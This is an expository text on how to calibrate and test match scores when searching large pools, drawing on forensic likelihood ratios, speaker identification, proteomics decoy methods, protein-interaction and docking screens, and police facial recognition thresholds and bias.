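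In *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, Neumann and Ausdemore (2019) argue that nobody should use score-based likelihood ratios to update a prior, though they accept that the ratios may have some merit as tools for making decisions. In their simulations, the ratios could unpredictably overstate or understate the evidence. They also found that some versions can support either of two competing suspects, depending on which one the analyst compares with the trace.

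Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024), in *Common or specific source, features or scores*, reply that a ratio based on a score uses less information but isn't wrong. They prove that using a score with the right probabilities never makes decisions worse on average, and that using the full data is on average at least as good as using the score. They also object that Neumann and Ausdemore simulated a few hand-picked sources, one of them about three standard deviations from the mean, instead of drawing sources from the population. They say it is natural to get different answers for the two suspects, because comparing the trace with each one uses different data.

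Boonstra and colleagues also show that a score is unlikely to be badly misleading. If two samples have the same source, there is at most a 1% chance that the full data would reduce the score's likelihood ratio by a factor of 100 or more.

Morrison had already heard a version of this defence at a conference, where someone suggested that the score itself could count as the evidence. Morrison answered that a score is only a reduced form of the original measurements, so the right benchmark is the ratio that uses all of them.

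Both sides agree that scores discard information. In the simulated population, 0.5 is the right likelihood ratio for somebody who knows only that the two values differ by 2. An analyst who has the values themselves should report 1.5 or 0.3. Forensic scientists turned to scores because complex data make the full calculation difficult. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) proposes using neural networks to do that calculation.

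### Judging a candidate against the rest of the pool

A search system has a cheap way to allow for typicality, because its pool is already a sample of other people. If a query resembles many candidates, a high score against one of them is weaker evidence. The simplest adjustment replaces a candidate's score, s, with

z = (s − mean of the other candidates' scores) / standard deviation of those scores

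Suppose the top candidate in a pool of 1,000 scores 0.80, and the others average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The top candidate is five standard deviations above that average, so its normalised score is 5. With a blurred query, the top candidate might also score 0.80 while the others average 0.48 with the same standard deviation, which gives a normalised score of 3.2. If wrong candidates' scores follow a bell curve, 3.2 is no better than the best of 1,000 wrong candidates would score on average, and in a pool of a million even a 5 would be unremarkable. A normalised score therefore still needs calibrating for a pool of the size being searched.

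*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) combines the two steps. It normalises the scores within each topic, to remove differences in scale between queries, and then converts them to probabilities with isotonic regression. But adding the same amount to every score in a topic leaves the normalised scores unchanged, so if all the documents on one topic score poorly because none is relevant, normalisation removes that information.

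Normalisation can also fail badly when the pool is an odd sample. In *Using the Enrollment Gallery as Evidence*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied software that labels who is speaking in a recorded meeting. The software compares each segment of speech with recordings of enrolled speakers, and either names the best match or rejects it. They measured how many of the enrolled speakers' segments the software named correctly when its threshold let through 1% of segments from people who were not enrolled.

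In real meetings with 53 enrolled speakers, the system named the speaker correctly in 81.6% of segments without normalisation. Three standard forms of normalisation raised this to about 85% when they used recordings of unrelated people for comparison, but lowered it to between 42% and 48% when they used the other enrolled speakers.

Heo and colleagues traced the failure to the way people had enrolled. Several speakers often came from the same meeting, and their recordings resembled each other because they shared a room and a microphone. One form of normalisation subtracts each speaker's average resemblance to the rest of the pool. For these speakers it subtracted too much, and the system rejected most of their speech from other meetings. False alarms then concentrated on speakers whose recordings resembled few others. On a synthetic test set of audiobook recordings, where sound conditions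 were nearly uniform, normalising against the enrolled speakers worked about as well as normalising against unrelated people.

Their alternative keeps the top candidate but subtracts two penalties from its score. One penalty grows with the spread of the segment's scores against the other enrolled speakers. A real recording of the candidate should be about equally unlike all of them. Someone who isn't enrolled often scores highly because of a shared room or microphone, which also raises the scores of several other speakers and widens the spread.

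The other penalty compares patterns of similarity to other speakers. Suppose Davis's enrolment recording sounds rather like Baker's and not at all like Clark's. A new recording of Davis should show the same pattern, even if a different microphone has raised or stretched all the scores. The system allows for this, and applies the penalty only if the remaining mismatch is larger than normal among Davis's own recordings.

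Applying both penalties raised accuracy from 81.6% to 85.3% on the real meetings and from 87.9% to 91.1% on the synthetic set, and required no recordings of unrelated people. Comparing patterns produced most of the gain on the synthetic set. Heo and colleagues also varied the number of enrolled speakers in that set, using four random selections for each pool smaller than 150.

| Enrolled speakers | Average change in accuracy |
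|---|---|
| 10 | Slightly negative |
| 30 | About +2 points |
| 75 | +3 to 4 points |
| 150 | +3 to 4 points |

In a pool of 10 speakers, each candidate has only nine others for comparison, which is too few to estimate the spread of scores reliably or to give each speaker a distinctive pattern. With 30 or more speakers, the method helped in every selection tested.

These pools are tiny next to a police database, and the experiments don't show whether the gain would keep growing in larger ones. The method improves the score but doesn't turn it into a probability. Heo and colleagues reset the threshold for each condition they tested, so an operator would still have to calibrate the new score on local recordings. The operator would also have to recompute everyone else's patterns whenever somebody joins or leaves the pool.

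## Testing the number when true matches are rare

A developer can test a speaker-labelling system for 150 people with a modest set of labelled recordings. Testing a search of a million candidates is much harder, because even a false match rate of one in a million produces about one false match per search on average, and a test on 10,000 pairs will probably not show an error that rare.

### What zero false matches can prove

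Suppose a developer compares n pairs of different people and no pair reaches the threshold. If the comparisons are independent and the false match rate is f, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − f)^n. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

For small f this gives n × f ≈ 3, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A test with no false matches shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false match rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 pairs, this bound is about 1 in 3,300, and a search of a million candidates at that rate would return about 300 wrong people. To show the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million comparisons with no false matches. A single false match raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

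A test can get three million pairs from only 2,450 photographs of different people, but each photograph appears in 2,449 of those pairs, so the comparisons are far from independent. If one person in 5,000 has a face that the software confuses with many others, a test with 2,450 people would probably include nobody like that.

A test set can also mislead because true matches are too common in it. Suppose a system has a hit rate of 80% and a false match rate of 0.1%.

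| Non-matching pairs for each true match | Share of reported matches that are false |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The right-hand column is the false discovery rate, the share of reported matches that are false. Biologists often report precision instead, the share that are true, so a false discovery rate of 10% is a precision of 90%. A developer who knows the real ratio can reweight the test results to fit it, much as one corrects a probability for a new base rate. But reweighting can't reveal rare errors that the test was too small to include.

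### When the average calibration error looks good

Developers often sum up calibration in one figure. They group cases by stated probability, measure the gap between that probability and the share of true cases in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

Suppose a system rates a million candidates. It correctly gives 999,900 of them a probability of practically zero and gives the other 100 a probability of 99%, but only 50 of those are true matches. The gap between the stated probability and the actual match rate is 49 percentage points for the top 100, but averaged over all million candidates it is only about 0.005 points. The user sees just the top 100, and half of them are wrong. A useful test has to measure the error among the reported matches separately.

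### Target-decoy testing

Proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, has a way to test confidence numbers when true matches are rare. A mass spectrometer breaks peptides, which are short pieces of protein, into fragments and records the fragments' masses as a spectrum. Software compares each spectrum with a database of peptides and assigns it the best-scoring one. Every spectrum therefore gets a match, as in a face search without a threshold, but *False discovery rates in spectral identification* reports that only 20% to 40% of these matches are plausible in most experiments.

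Most laboratories estimate the errors with decoys. They make one for every real peptide in the database by reversing or shuffling its sequence. They then search the real peptides and decoys together, so that the two compete for each spectrum, and count how many of each score above the threshold. *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* (Wen, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to a 2007 paper by Elias and Gygi.

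Suppose 1,000 matches to real peptides and 10 matches to decoys pass. All 10 decoy matches are wrong. If a wrong match is as likely to be to a real peptide as to a decoy, about 10 of the 1,000 real-peptide matches are wrong too, which is a false discovery rate of about 1%. If the search included twice as many decoys as real peptides, 10 decoy matches would suggest only about five wrong matches to real peptides.

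A slightly stricter version adds one to the number of decoys, which makes the estimate 11/1,000, or 1.1%. Statisticians have proved that this version keeps the average false discovery rate below the chosen level. Adding one matters most for short lists. If 20 real peptides and no decoys pass, the estimate is 5% instead of zero.

The laboratory doesn't need to know how many spectra have a right answer in the database, or how to turn a score into a probability. The decoys go through the same search as the real peptides, so the number of decoy matches reflects the size of the database and the quality of the spectra. BLAST's E-value predicts the number of chance matches from a formula, whereas the laboratory estimates it by counting decoy matches.

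The 1% error rate describes the whole list of 1,000 peptides. If 8 of the 10 decoys scored about as low as the weakest 100 real peptides, about 8% of those 100 are wrong, compared with about 0.2% of the other 900. A biologist who picks one peptide near the threshold and quotes 1% as its chance of being wrong is much too confident. The rate is also an average over many possible experiments, so one list could easily contain five errors or fifteen.

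### When decoys mislead

The estimate is too low if wrong matches land on real peptides more often than on decoys. This can happen because two different real peptides can have similar spectra, for example when they come from related proteins, and shuffled sequences don't have that similarity. A face-search operator who used photographs of strangers as decoys would also underestimate wrong matches if the database included siblings of the people being searched for.

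Software can also undermine the test by using the decoys to improve its ranking. Many programs train a model to distinguish matches to real peptides from matches to decoys. The model may then rank decoys lower without doing the same to wrong matches to real peptides.

Laboratories check for such problems with entrapment. They add more peptides that can't be in the sample, such as castor-bean peptides for a human sample, but the software treats these as real. If E entrapment peptides and T original peptides pass, and the entrapment database is r times as large as the original one, the estimated share of errors in the combined list is

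E(1 + 1/r) / (T + E)

Suppose the software reports 990 original and 10 entrapment peptides at a claimed false discovery rate of 1%, and the two databases are the same size. The formula gives 2%, because the 10 entrapment peptides suggest another 10 errors among the original peptides. Leaving out 1/r gives 1%, so the software seems to meet its claimed rate. But this shorter formula counts only the errors among the entrapment peptides, so it can show that the true rate is higher than claimed but can't confirm that the software meets its claim.

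Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 published entrapment analyses and judged only three to be valid evidence that a program controlled its errors. Some used the shorter formula, and others used a different one that usually gives too low an estimate. *ProjDIA*, which describes a newer search program, reports both the plain entrapment rate and the corrected estimate.

Wen and colleagues also developed a tighter upper estimate, which pairs each real peptide with its own shuffled copy, and used it to test programs for two kinds of experiment. In the older kind, the instrument selects one peptide at a time to break up. Four well-established programs appeared to keep their errors near the claimed rate on this kind of data. In the newer kind, called data-independent acquisition, the instrument breaks up many peptides at once and the software must disentangle the mixture. None of the three programs tested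 on such data controlled its errors consistently. These are some of the results at a claimed false discovery rate of 1%.

| Program and data | What it identified | Estimated share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN, human cells (timsTOF instrument) | Peptides | 0.6–1.1% |
| DIA-NN, single cells | Peptides | 2.3–4.7% |
| Spectronaut, single cells | Peptides | 3.8–7.6% |
| EncyclopeDIA, human cells (Lumos instrument) | Proteins | 6.7–9.1% |

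Most of the peptide results were inconclusive because their ranges included 1%, but most of the protein results were clearly above 1%. It is harder to keep errors out of protein lists because correct peptides tend to come from the same few proteins, while wrong ones are spread across many. If 1,000 correct peptides come from 200 proteins and 10 wrong ones each point to a different protein that isn't in the sample, about 1% of the peptides are wrong but almost 5% of the proteins are.

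A program that underestimates its errors can look better than its rivals. On the single-cell data, DIA-NN reported 48% more peptides at its own 1% threshold than at a threshold where the estimated error really was 1%. A laboratory comparing programs by the number of discoveries at "1%" would have counted those extra peptides in DIA-NN's favour.

Madej and Lam object that it is circular to use shuffled entrapment peptides to test software that relies on shuffled decoys, since both may miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues accept that the objection has some merit, but most of their evidence against the three programs comes from the lower estimate, which requires only that the entrapment peptides be absent from the sample. The objection is stronger against the favourable results for the older kind of experiment, although Wen and colleagues got similar results when they took the entrapment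 peptides from another species.

### Screening 200 million protein pairs

Human cells make about 20,000 kinds of protein, which form about 200 million possible pairs. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, can also predict how two proteins would fit together, so biologists have started using it to search for pairs that interact.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting protein protein interactions in the human proteome*, estimated that there are 74,000 to 200,000 true interactions and assumed that about one protein pair in 1,000 interacts. They tested several tools on 3,000 well-supported interactions and 30,000 random pairs. This test set had only 10 random pairs for each true one, so they counted each true pair as a hundredth of a pair when calculating precision, to match the assumed rate.

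The best tool depended on the ratio of random pairs to true ones. At 10 to one, AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3 did best. At 1,000 to one, they did substantially worse than Zhang and colleagues' own network, RF2-PPI, at telling true pairs from random ones, even though they predict the structures of protein complexes better. They may do worse because their developers trained them only on proteins that bind, so they tend to fit any two proteins together.

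Even 30,000 random pairs give only a rough estimate of precision. Suppose a tool finds 900 of the 3,000 true pairs, and those 900 count as nine after the reweighting. One false match among the random pairs makes the estimated precision 90%, and two make it 82%. With no false matches the estimate would be 100%, but the 3/n bound would still allow a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, which would make the precision as low as 75%.

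For the full search, Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs known to occupy different parts of the cell and used a quick statistical filter to cut the rest to 43.6 million. They scored those with RF2-PPI, then ran AlphaFold 2 on the best 1.9 million. This gave 4,379 predicted interactions at an estimated precision of 90%. A separate search of pairs with some earlier evidence, such as a laboratory hit or a genetic link, brought the total to 17,849. Random pairs needed a score close to 0.99 to reach 90% precision, but a much lower score was enough for pairs with earlier evidence, because more of those were likely to be real interactions from the start.

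The assumed base rate of one in 1,000 corresponds to the top of Zhang and colleagues' range. If there are only 74,000 true interactions, a threshold that gives 90% precision under their assumption would give about 77%.

*Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping* (2026) describes an independent laboratory check of 3,222 randomly sampled predictions. The researchers put each pair of proteins into yeast cells engineered to give a signal if the two bind. Such tests miss most true interactions (one version detected 22% of a set of known yeast pairs and none of the random pairs), so the share of positives doesn't measure precision directly. The researchers therefore compared the predicted pairs with well-documented ones. The predicted pairs tested positive as often as the well-documented ones after the researchers raised the score thresholds somewhat, which kept 89% of the predictions.

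That is good support for the list as a whole, but a disproportionate number of the excluded predictions were new. Of the predictions that remained, 82% had appeared in some form in earlier experiments. Biologists run these screens partly to find unknown interactions, and precision for those can be lower than the 90% average. In Zhang and colleagues' list, 3,631 of the 17,849 pairs were missing from the main databases. If 95% of the known pairs were correct, an overall precision of 90% would mean that only about 70% of the new pairs were correct.

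### The Predictomes test and its larger successor

In *Predictomes, a classifier-curated database of AlphaFold-modeled protein-protein interactions*, Schmid and Walter (2025) estimate that less than 1% of random protein pairs interact. But when they ran AlphaFold-Multimer on 40,000 random pairs, it predicted confident contacts for about a quarter of them. To pick out the real interactions, they trained a classifier called SPOC that uses the predicted structures together with biological data, such as whether cells make the two proteins at the same times.

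By one estimate, a search of all human proteins would have about 80 false pairs for each true one among those with predicted contacts. The tests of SPOC therefore used up to 128 false pairs for each true one, instead of relying on equal numbers of each. At 128 to one and a false discovery rate of 5%, SPOC found 50% of the true pairs, while the best of the standard confidence measures found 11%.

Above a score of 0.89, SPOC made no false matches in this test and still found about half the true pairs. The test had 2,912 false pairs, so by the 3/n bound the false match rate could be as high as about 1 in 970. With 128 false pairs for every true one, up to 21% of the reported pairs would then be false. Schmid and Walter caution that the apparent rate of zero may not hold for real data.

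A larger test soon found errors above that score. In *Proteome-wide in silico screening for human protein-protein interactions*, Schmid, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a fast classifier to rank all 200 million pairs, ran AlphaFold-Multimer on the best 1.6 million and scored the results with SPOC. To estimate the false discovery rate, they drew 250 true pairs and 249,750 random ones, and repeated this 100 times. The rate was 10% for scores above 0.86 and still 7% at 0.915. The increase is partly due to the lower base rate, now one true pair in 1,000, but a 7% rate at 0.915 also means that some random pairs scored above 0.89.

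The random draw had to be repeated because a single draw of 249,750 pairs would contain only about two false matches above 0.86. The screen reported 16,469 pairs above that threshold, and a 10% false discovery rate implies that about 1,650 of them are false, which is about eight per million across 200 million pairs.

This list and Zhang and colleagues' share 5,892 pairs, but the overlap is weaker confirmation than it seems because the fast classifier used RF2-PPI's scores as one of its inputs. Schmid and colleagues also confirmed two new interactions in the laboratory by showing that changes to the predicted contact points stopped the proteins from binding, but two chosen examples aren't enough to establish whether 90% of the list is right.

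The precision estimate may also be too high for the 5,084 interactions reported as new. SPOC gives considerable weight to how many earlier experiments found a pair together, and the known interactions in a test set tend to have more such experiments than undiscovered ones do. But some random pairs counted as errors may be real interactions that nobody has found yet, which would make the estimate too low.

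### Docking and impostor molecules

In molecular docking, software fits small molecules into a pocket on a protein and scores the fit, so that chemists can make the most promising ones and test them as possible drugs. Since 2016, the libraries of available molecules have grown from 3.5 million to more than 29 billion. Suppliers have never made most of these molecules but could make them to order.

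In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) found that docking scores kept improving as libraries grew past a billion molecules, but the very best scores improved suspiciously fast. Many of these scores were due to errors in the scoring function, the formula that rates how well a molecule fits its target. When they docked 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, more than 98% of the top 100 had scored well because the software had modelled them in the wrong chemical form. Molecules with such misleading scores almost disappeared below the top 100,000.

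This is a more extreme case than the optimizer's curse, where ordinary random error inflates the winner's score. It also shows that a good average can hide poor results among the top-ranked candidates. Researchers usually run a small control screen with known molecules before a large screen, but the impostors are too rare to appear in the small one. The impostors also differ from one protein to the next, so fixing one flaw in the scoring function may not help with the next target.

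Lyu and colleagues give a simplified example in which one molecule in 100,000 is an impostor that outscores everything else. A library of a million molecules contains 10 impostors, so if a laboratory tests the top 100, 10 of those will be impostors. A library of a billion contains 10,000, so all of the top 100 will be impostors.

They suggest choosing molecules from several ranges of the ranking. In their simulations of large libraries, taking 20 molecules from each of five ranges between the top 100 and the top million cut the share of impostors from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Another option is to rescore the leading molecules with a different scoring function, which may have different flaws.

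Laboratory results nevertheless favour large libraries so far. In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), researchers docked 1.7 billion molecules against beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from some antibiotics, and tested 1,521 of them. The hit rate, the share of tested molecules that worked, was twice that of an earlier screen of 99 million molecules, and the hits were more potent. The hit rate rose steadily as docking scores improved, which would not have happened if impostors had dominated the top of the range tested.

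The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers tested only 44 molecules from the smaller library. If 10% of the molecules in such a screen work, a sample of 44 could easily contain from one to eight that do. When the researchers drew smaller samples from their own 1,521 results, the hit rate stabilized only after several hundred molecules. They also found 50 times as many inhibitors as in the earlier screen, but they had tested 35 times as many molecules.

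*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports a similar comparison between libraries of 2.6 billion and 7 million molecules. The larger library again gave more potent molecules, though only 34 from the smaller one were tested in the laboratory. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* also concludes that comparisons so far suggest larger libraries give better hit rates and potency.

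### Whether true candidates grow with the pool

A face search has at most one right person to find, so adding strangers to a pool that already contains that person can only add false matches. But a chemical library can contain many molecules that work. If 100 working molecules and 10 false matches score above the threshold in a library of a million, then 100,000 working molecules and 10,000 false matches would score above it in a library of a billion molecules of the same kind. In both libraries, 91% of the molecules above the threshold work.

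A laboratory can test only a small part of that list, so the order matters too. If the impostors are scattered through the list, the top 100 will contain about 91 good molecules from either library, and those from the larger one may bind more strongly because there were more to choose from. If all the impostors score above all the good molecules, the top 100 will contain 90 good ones from the small library and none from the large one. The results from Lyu and colleagues and from the beta-lactamase screen are compatible because a larger library can contain many more good molecules and still have a worse top 100.

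A laboratory can find out which situation it is in by testing molecules from across the range of scores. Lyu and colleagues describe two earlier projects, on the dopamine D4 and sigma-2 receptors, in which researchers tested about 500 molecules this way. The hit rate rose with the score and then levelled off, leaving hundreds of thousands of molecules with a similar chance of working. The researchers could therefore skip the suspicious molecules at the very top and lose little.

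## Choosing between one answer, a list and no answer

A drug laboratory can test hundreds of molecules and discard the ones that don't work. But police who follow up a wrong candidate from a face search may question or arrest an innocent person, so the operator has to decide when the software should name anyone.

### Identification and investigation

The software can return only the candidates whose scores reach a threshold, return a list of fixed length regardless of the scores, or report that it found nobody suitable. NIST (2021) calls a search with a threshold (T > 0) "identification" and a search without one (T = 0) "investigation".

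In an example from Grother's slides, eight candidates have scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. In an investigation, a reviewer looks at all eight. With a threshold of 3.0, the software reports only the top candidate, and with a threshold of 3.5, it reports none.

When the wanted person isn't in the pool, a search that always returns a fixed-length list has a false positive identification rate of 100%, however accurate the algorithm is. The reviewer then has to reject every candidate, and reviewers make many mistakes when doing this.

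The main argument for a list is that the right person sometimes gets a weak score. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first, but with a score too low to distinguish the match from a false one.

### Setting the threshold

An operator can start from the number of false alarms that staff can handle. Suppose a police force expects to run 10,000 searches a year for people who aren't in its database and can check 30 false alarms, so it can tolerate a false positive identification rate of 0.3%. It searches the full database for 10,000 people known to be absent, records the top score from each search, and sets the threshold so that only 30 of those scores reach it. This works even for algorithms that don't follow the binomial formula. The force then searches for people known to be in the database to see how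 many the threshold misses.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows this trade-off in the Cognitec algorithm, which UK police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched a pool of about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the pool and 3,914 for people who were not.

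| Threshold | Right person found, per 1,000 searches for people in the pool | False alarms, per 1,000 searches for people outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 is worthwhile because it finds another 5.5% of the people who are in the database and adds false alarms in only 0.2% of searches for absent people. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 finds only another 0.5% and adds false alarms in 10.4% of searches for absent people. If half of the wanted people are in the database, this second change produces about 21 extra false alarms for each extra true match. If a tenth of them are, it produces nearly 190.

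The real database is also about a hundred times as large as the test pool, with more than 19 million photographs. Under the binomial model, a false positive identification rate of 0.2% in the test pool would become about 19% in the full database. This estimate is rough because the two pools have different mixes of people and false matches may cluster on certain queries.

### Unequal errors at each threshold

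At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate was 2.7% overall, but 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. At 0.90 there were no false positives in any group, but the hit rate was 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

These errors harm different people. In a police search, a false match harms someone in the database who may become a suspect, while a missed match mostly harms the victim of the crime, because the person in the photograph remains unidentified.

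A threshold can make the list of suspects less balanced while still protecting every group. In searches for people not in the database, with equal numbers from each group, Black women were the top candidate 20% of the time when there was no threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, they made up 37% of top candidates, but only 34% of searches returned anyone, so a Black woman was the top candidate in about 13% of all searches. For white men, the figure fell from 13% to about 1%. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears on the lists more than the algorithm's bias does.

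### When police wanted more leads

UK police chiefs learned of these differences in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

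We can't tell from the drop from 56% to 14% how many useful leads the police lost. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lowered the hit rate by only about 8 percentage points. If the police thresholds were in that range, either most of the lost leads were false or the true matches in police images scored much lower than those in the test. The police could find out which by sampling searches that returned someone only at the lower threshold and checking how many of those candidates were correct.

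An operator can also lower the threshold after a search returns nobody. Grother gives an example based on Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police. A search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing, so the investigator lowers it to 42 and gets two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8.

Leads from a second attempt are much less reliable. Suppose police search with the Cognitec algorithm at 0.85 and, if nobody appears, search again at 0.70. At the laboratory's rates, 1,000 searches for people in the pool and 1,000 for people outside it would give these results.

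| Attempt | Searches that find the right person | Searches that find only wrong people | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 99.8% |
| Second, at 0.70 | 24 | 324 | 7% |

An investigator may still want the second set of leads when a case has no others. But the record should show which attempt produced each candidate, because a colleague who knows only that "the system returned a match" can't tell a 99.8% lead from a 7% one.

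### The replacement algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes the same test on the algorithm that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has chosen as a replacement. The algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches for people who were in the database, with scores between 3,981 and 18,922. In searches for people who were not in the database, no candidate scored above 3,051. Any threshold between 3,051 and 3,981 therefore gave a hit rate of 100% and no false positives.

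Finding no false positives in 3,914 searches is an excellent result, but the test was small compared with the job. If the searches were independent, the 3/n rule would put the false-positive rate below about 0.08%. However, they came from only 401 people, and treating each person as one trial raises the bound to about 0.75%. The laboratory also excluded comparisons between two identical twins, whose scores were as high as those of true matches.

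The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm has no statistically significant bias. The test supports this for thresholds between 3051 and 3981. At a stricter threshold of 7727, the hit rate was 90% for Black women and 95% for Black men, a statistically significant difference. At a looser threshold of 2010, people aged 42 or over had significantly fewer false positives than younger people.

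Whether police can keep their threshold in the gap depends on their images. The volunteers' photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. If true matches from street cameras score below 3000, police will have to lower the threshold or miss those matches.

### Searching 12 million mugshots

The best algorithms now make very few errors on good photographs, even when they search millions. In April 2025, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07% in NIST's test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's trade news report *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score* says that NIST compares developers' miss rates at a false positive identification rate of 0.3%.

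At those rates, 10,000 searches for people in the database would miss seven, and 10,000 searches for people outside it would produce 30 false alarms. A reported match would be right about 99.7% of the time if half of the wanted people were in the database, and about 77% of the time if only one in 100 were. Achieving this requires a false match rate of roughly one in four billion.

Newer algorithms may do better. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had placed first in the 12-million test, though it gave no error rate. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between developers are narrowing.

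In a harder test, Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a pool of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, for photographs that included one in shadow, one in full profile and one taken 17 years later. They did poorly on a few others. For one photograph, one algorithm ranked him 15th and the rest failed, and for another he did not appear in the top 50. The test covered only one person, but it shows that the algorithms can work on photographs very different from standard mugshots.

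According to Grother, a face search will succeed if the operator uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. He lists exceptions such as twins and covered faces.

Police searches often don't meet all of these conditions. The wanted person may never have had a mugshot taken. Detroit police ran nine face searches in 2025, and one produced an investigative lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The other eight may have failed because of poor images or because the person wasn't in the database.

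Stored photographs also go out of date, especially those of teenagers. When a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched 1.6 million border photographs for people first photographed as young teenagers ten years earlier, it missed 15.5% of the females and 22.3% of the males.

Many crime images come from surveillance cameras, with blur, low resolution or a head turned away. Grother's slides show that turning the head raises both the miss rate and the false match rate, so changing the threshold can't fix both problems. Some US police have also searched with artists' sketches, or with photographs edited to add features from somebody else's face. We can learn little from NIST's mugshot results about how such searches perform.

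### Ten matchers and one name

Poor images make it hard to choose a threshold in advance. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) tested a way to decide, without using scores, whether the wanted person is in the pool. They ran each search on ten separately trained face matchers. If all ten ranked the same candidate first, the researchers concluded that the wanted person was in the pool. Otherwise, they concluded that the person was absent.

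This works because every matcher should rank a true match first, but matchers often disagree about which stranger looks most similar. When the ten matchers searched with good images of people who weren't in the database, they named about four different people per image on average.

The researchers used mugshots of Black men and made some query images worse by blurring or shrinking them to 18 × 18 or 14 × 14 pixels. They compared unanimity with two kinds of threshold. The fixed threshold was the one that worked best for good images. The ideal threshold was the one that worked best for each pool and image quality, which a real operator couldn't know beforehand. These are the results for a pool of about 12,900 people with two photographs each.

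| Query image | Method | People in the pool judged present | Absent people judged absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unanimity | 100% | 93.9% | 96.9% |
| Original | Fixed threshold | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Original | Ideal threshold | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | Unanimity | 84.2% | 96.7% | 90.4% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | Fixed threshold | 33.0% | 100% | 66.5% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | Ideal threshold | 89.5% | 89.2% | 89.4% |
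| 14 × 14 pixels | Unanimity | 33.0% | 98.4% | 65.7% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | Fixed threshold | 0.9% | 100% | 50.4% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | Ideal threshold | 64.4% | 65.1% | 64.8% |

The fixed threshold was best on good images but rejected almost everyone on the worst ones. Unanimity did about as well as the ideal threshold on poor images, without any adjustment. Automatic ratings of each image's quality are an imperfect guide to choosing a threshold. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that poor ratings did not always predict matching failures in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency.

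When the person being searched for was in the pool and the matchers were unanimous, they named the right person in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 66% to 84% for the ideal threshold on the worst images. The 97% to 100% figure leaves out searches for people who weren't in the pool, so it isn't the probability that a unanimous match is right.

We can treat agreement among all the matchers as evidence that the person is in the pool, and measure its strength with a likelihood ratio. On original images, the matchers agreed in 100% of searches for people in the pool and 6.1% of searches for absent people, a ratio of about 16. The ratio was about 26 for the 18-pixel images and 21 for the 14-pixel ones. Agreement therefore meant much the same whatever the image quality, which is an advantage over a raw score. But it is only moderately strong evidence. If one in ten of the people searched for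 is in the pool, a unanimous match on the worst images is right about 68% of the time. On good images, reaching the fixed threshold is much stronger evidence than agreement, with a likelihood ratio of about 500.

Disagreement is weak evidence of absence when the image is bad. If half of the wanted people are in the pool, someone whose 14-pixel image produces no agreement still has about a 40% chance of being there, so a result of "no match found" shouldn't rule that person out.

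The operator can adjust the balance by changing the number of matchers. In a pool of 12,500 people, using two matchers instead of ten raised the share of people judged present from 33% to 57% on the worst images. It also raised the share of absent people wrongly judged present from under 2% to about 25%.

Pangelinan and colleagues caution that they degraded good photographs artificially and tested only one demographic group. Their ten matchers had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values, so more varied matchers might make fewer of the same mistakes. The size of the pool is the biggest uncertainty, because a database of millions is more likely to contain a lookalike that all ten matchers choose.

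### How long should a list be?

Police lists can be very long. In 2019, the New York police system returned 200 or more possible matches per search. Elsewhere in the US, police investigated and eventually charged somebody whom the software had ranked 319th by similarity to the query.

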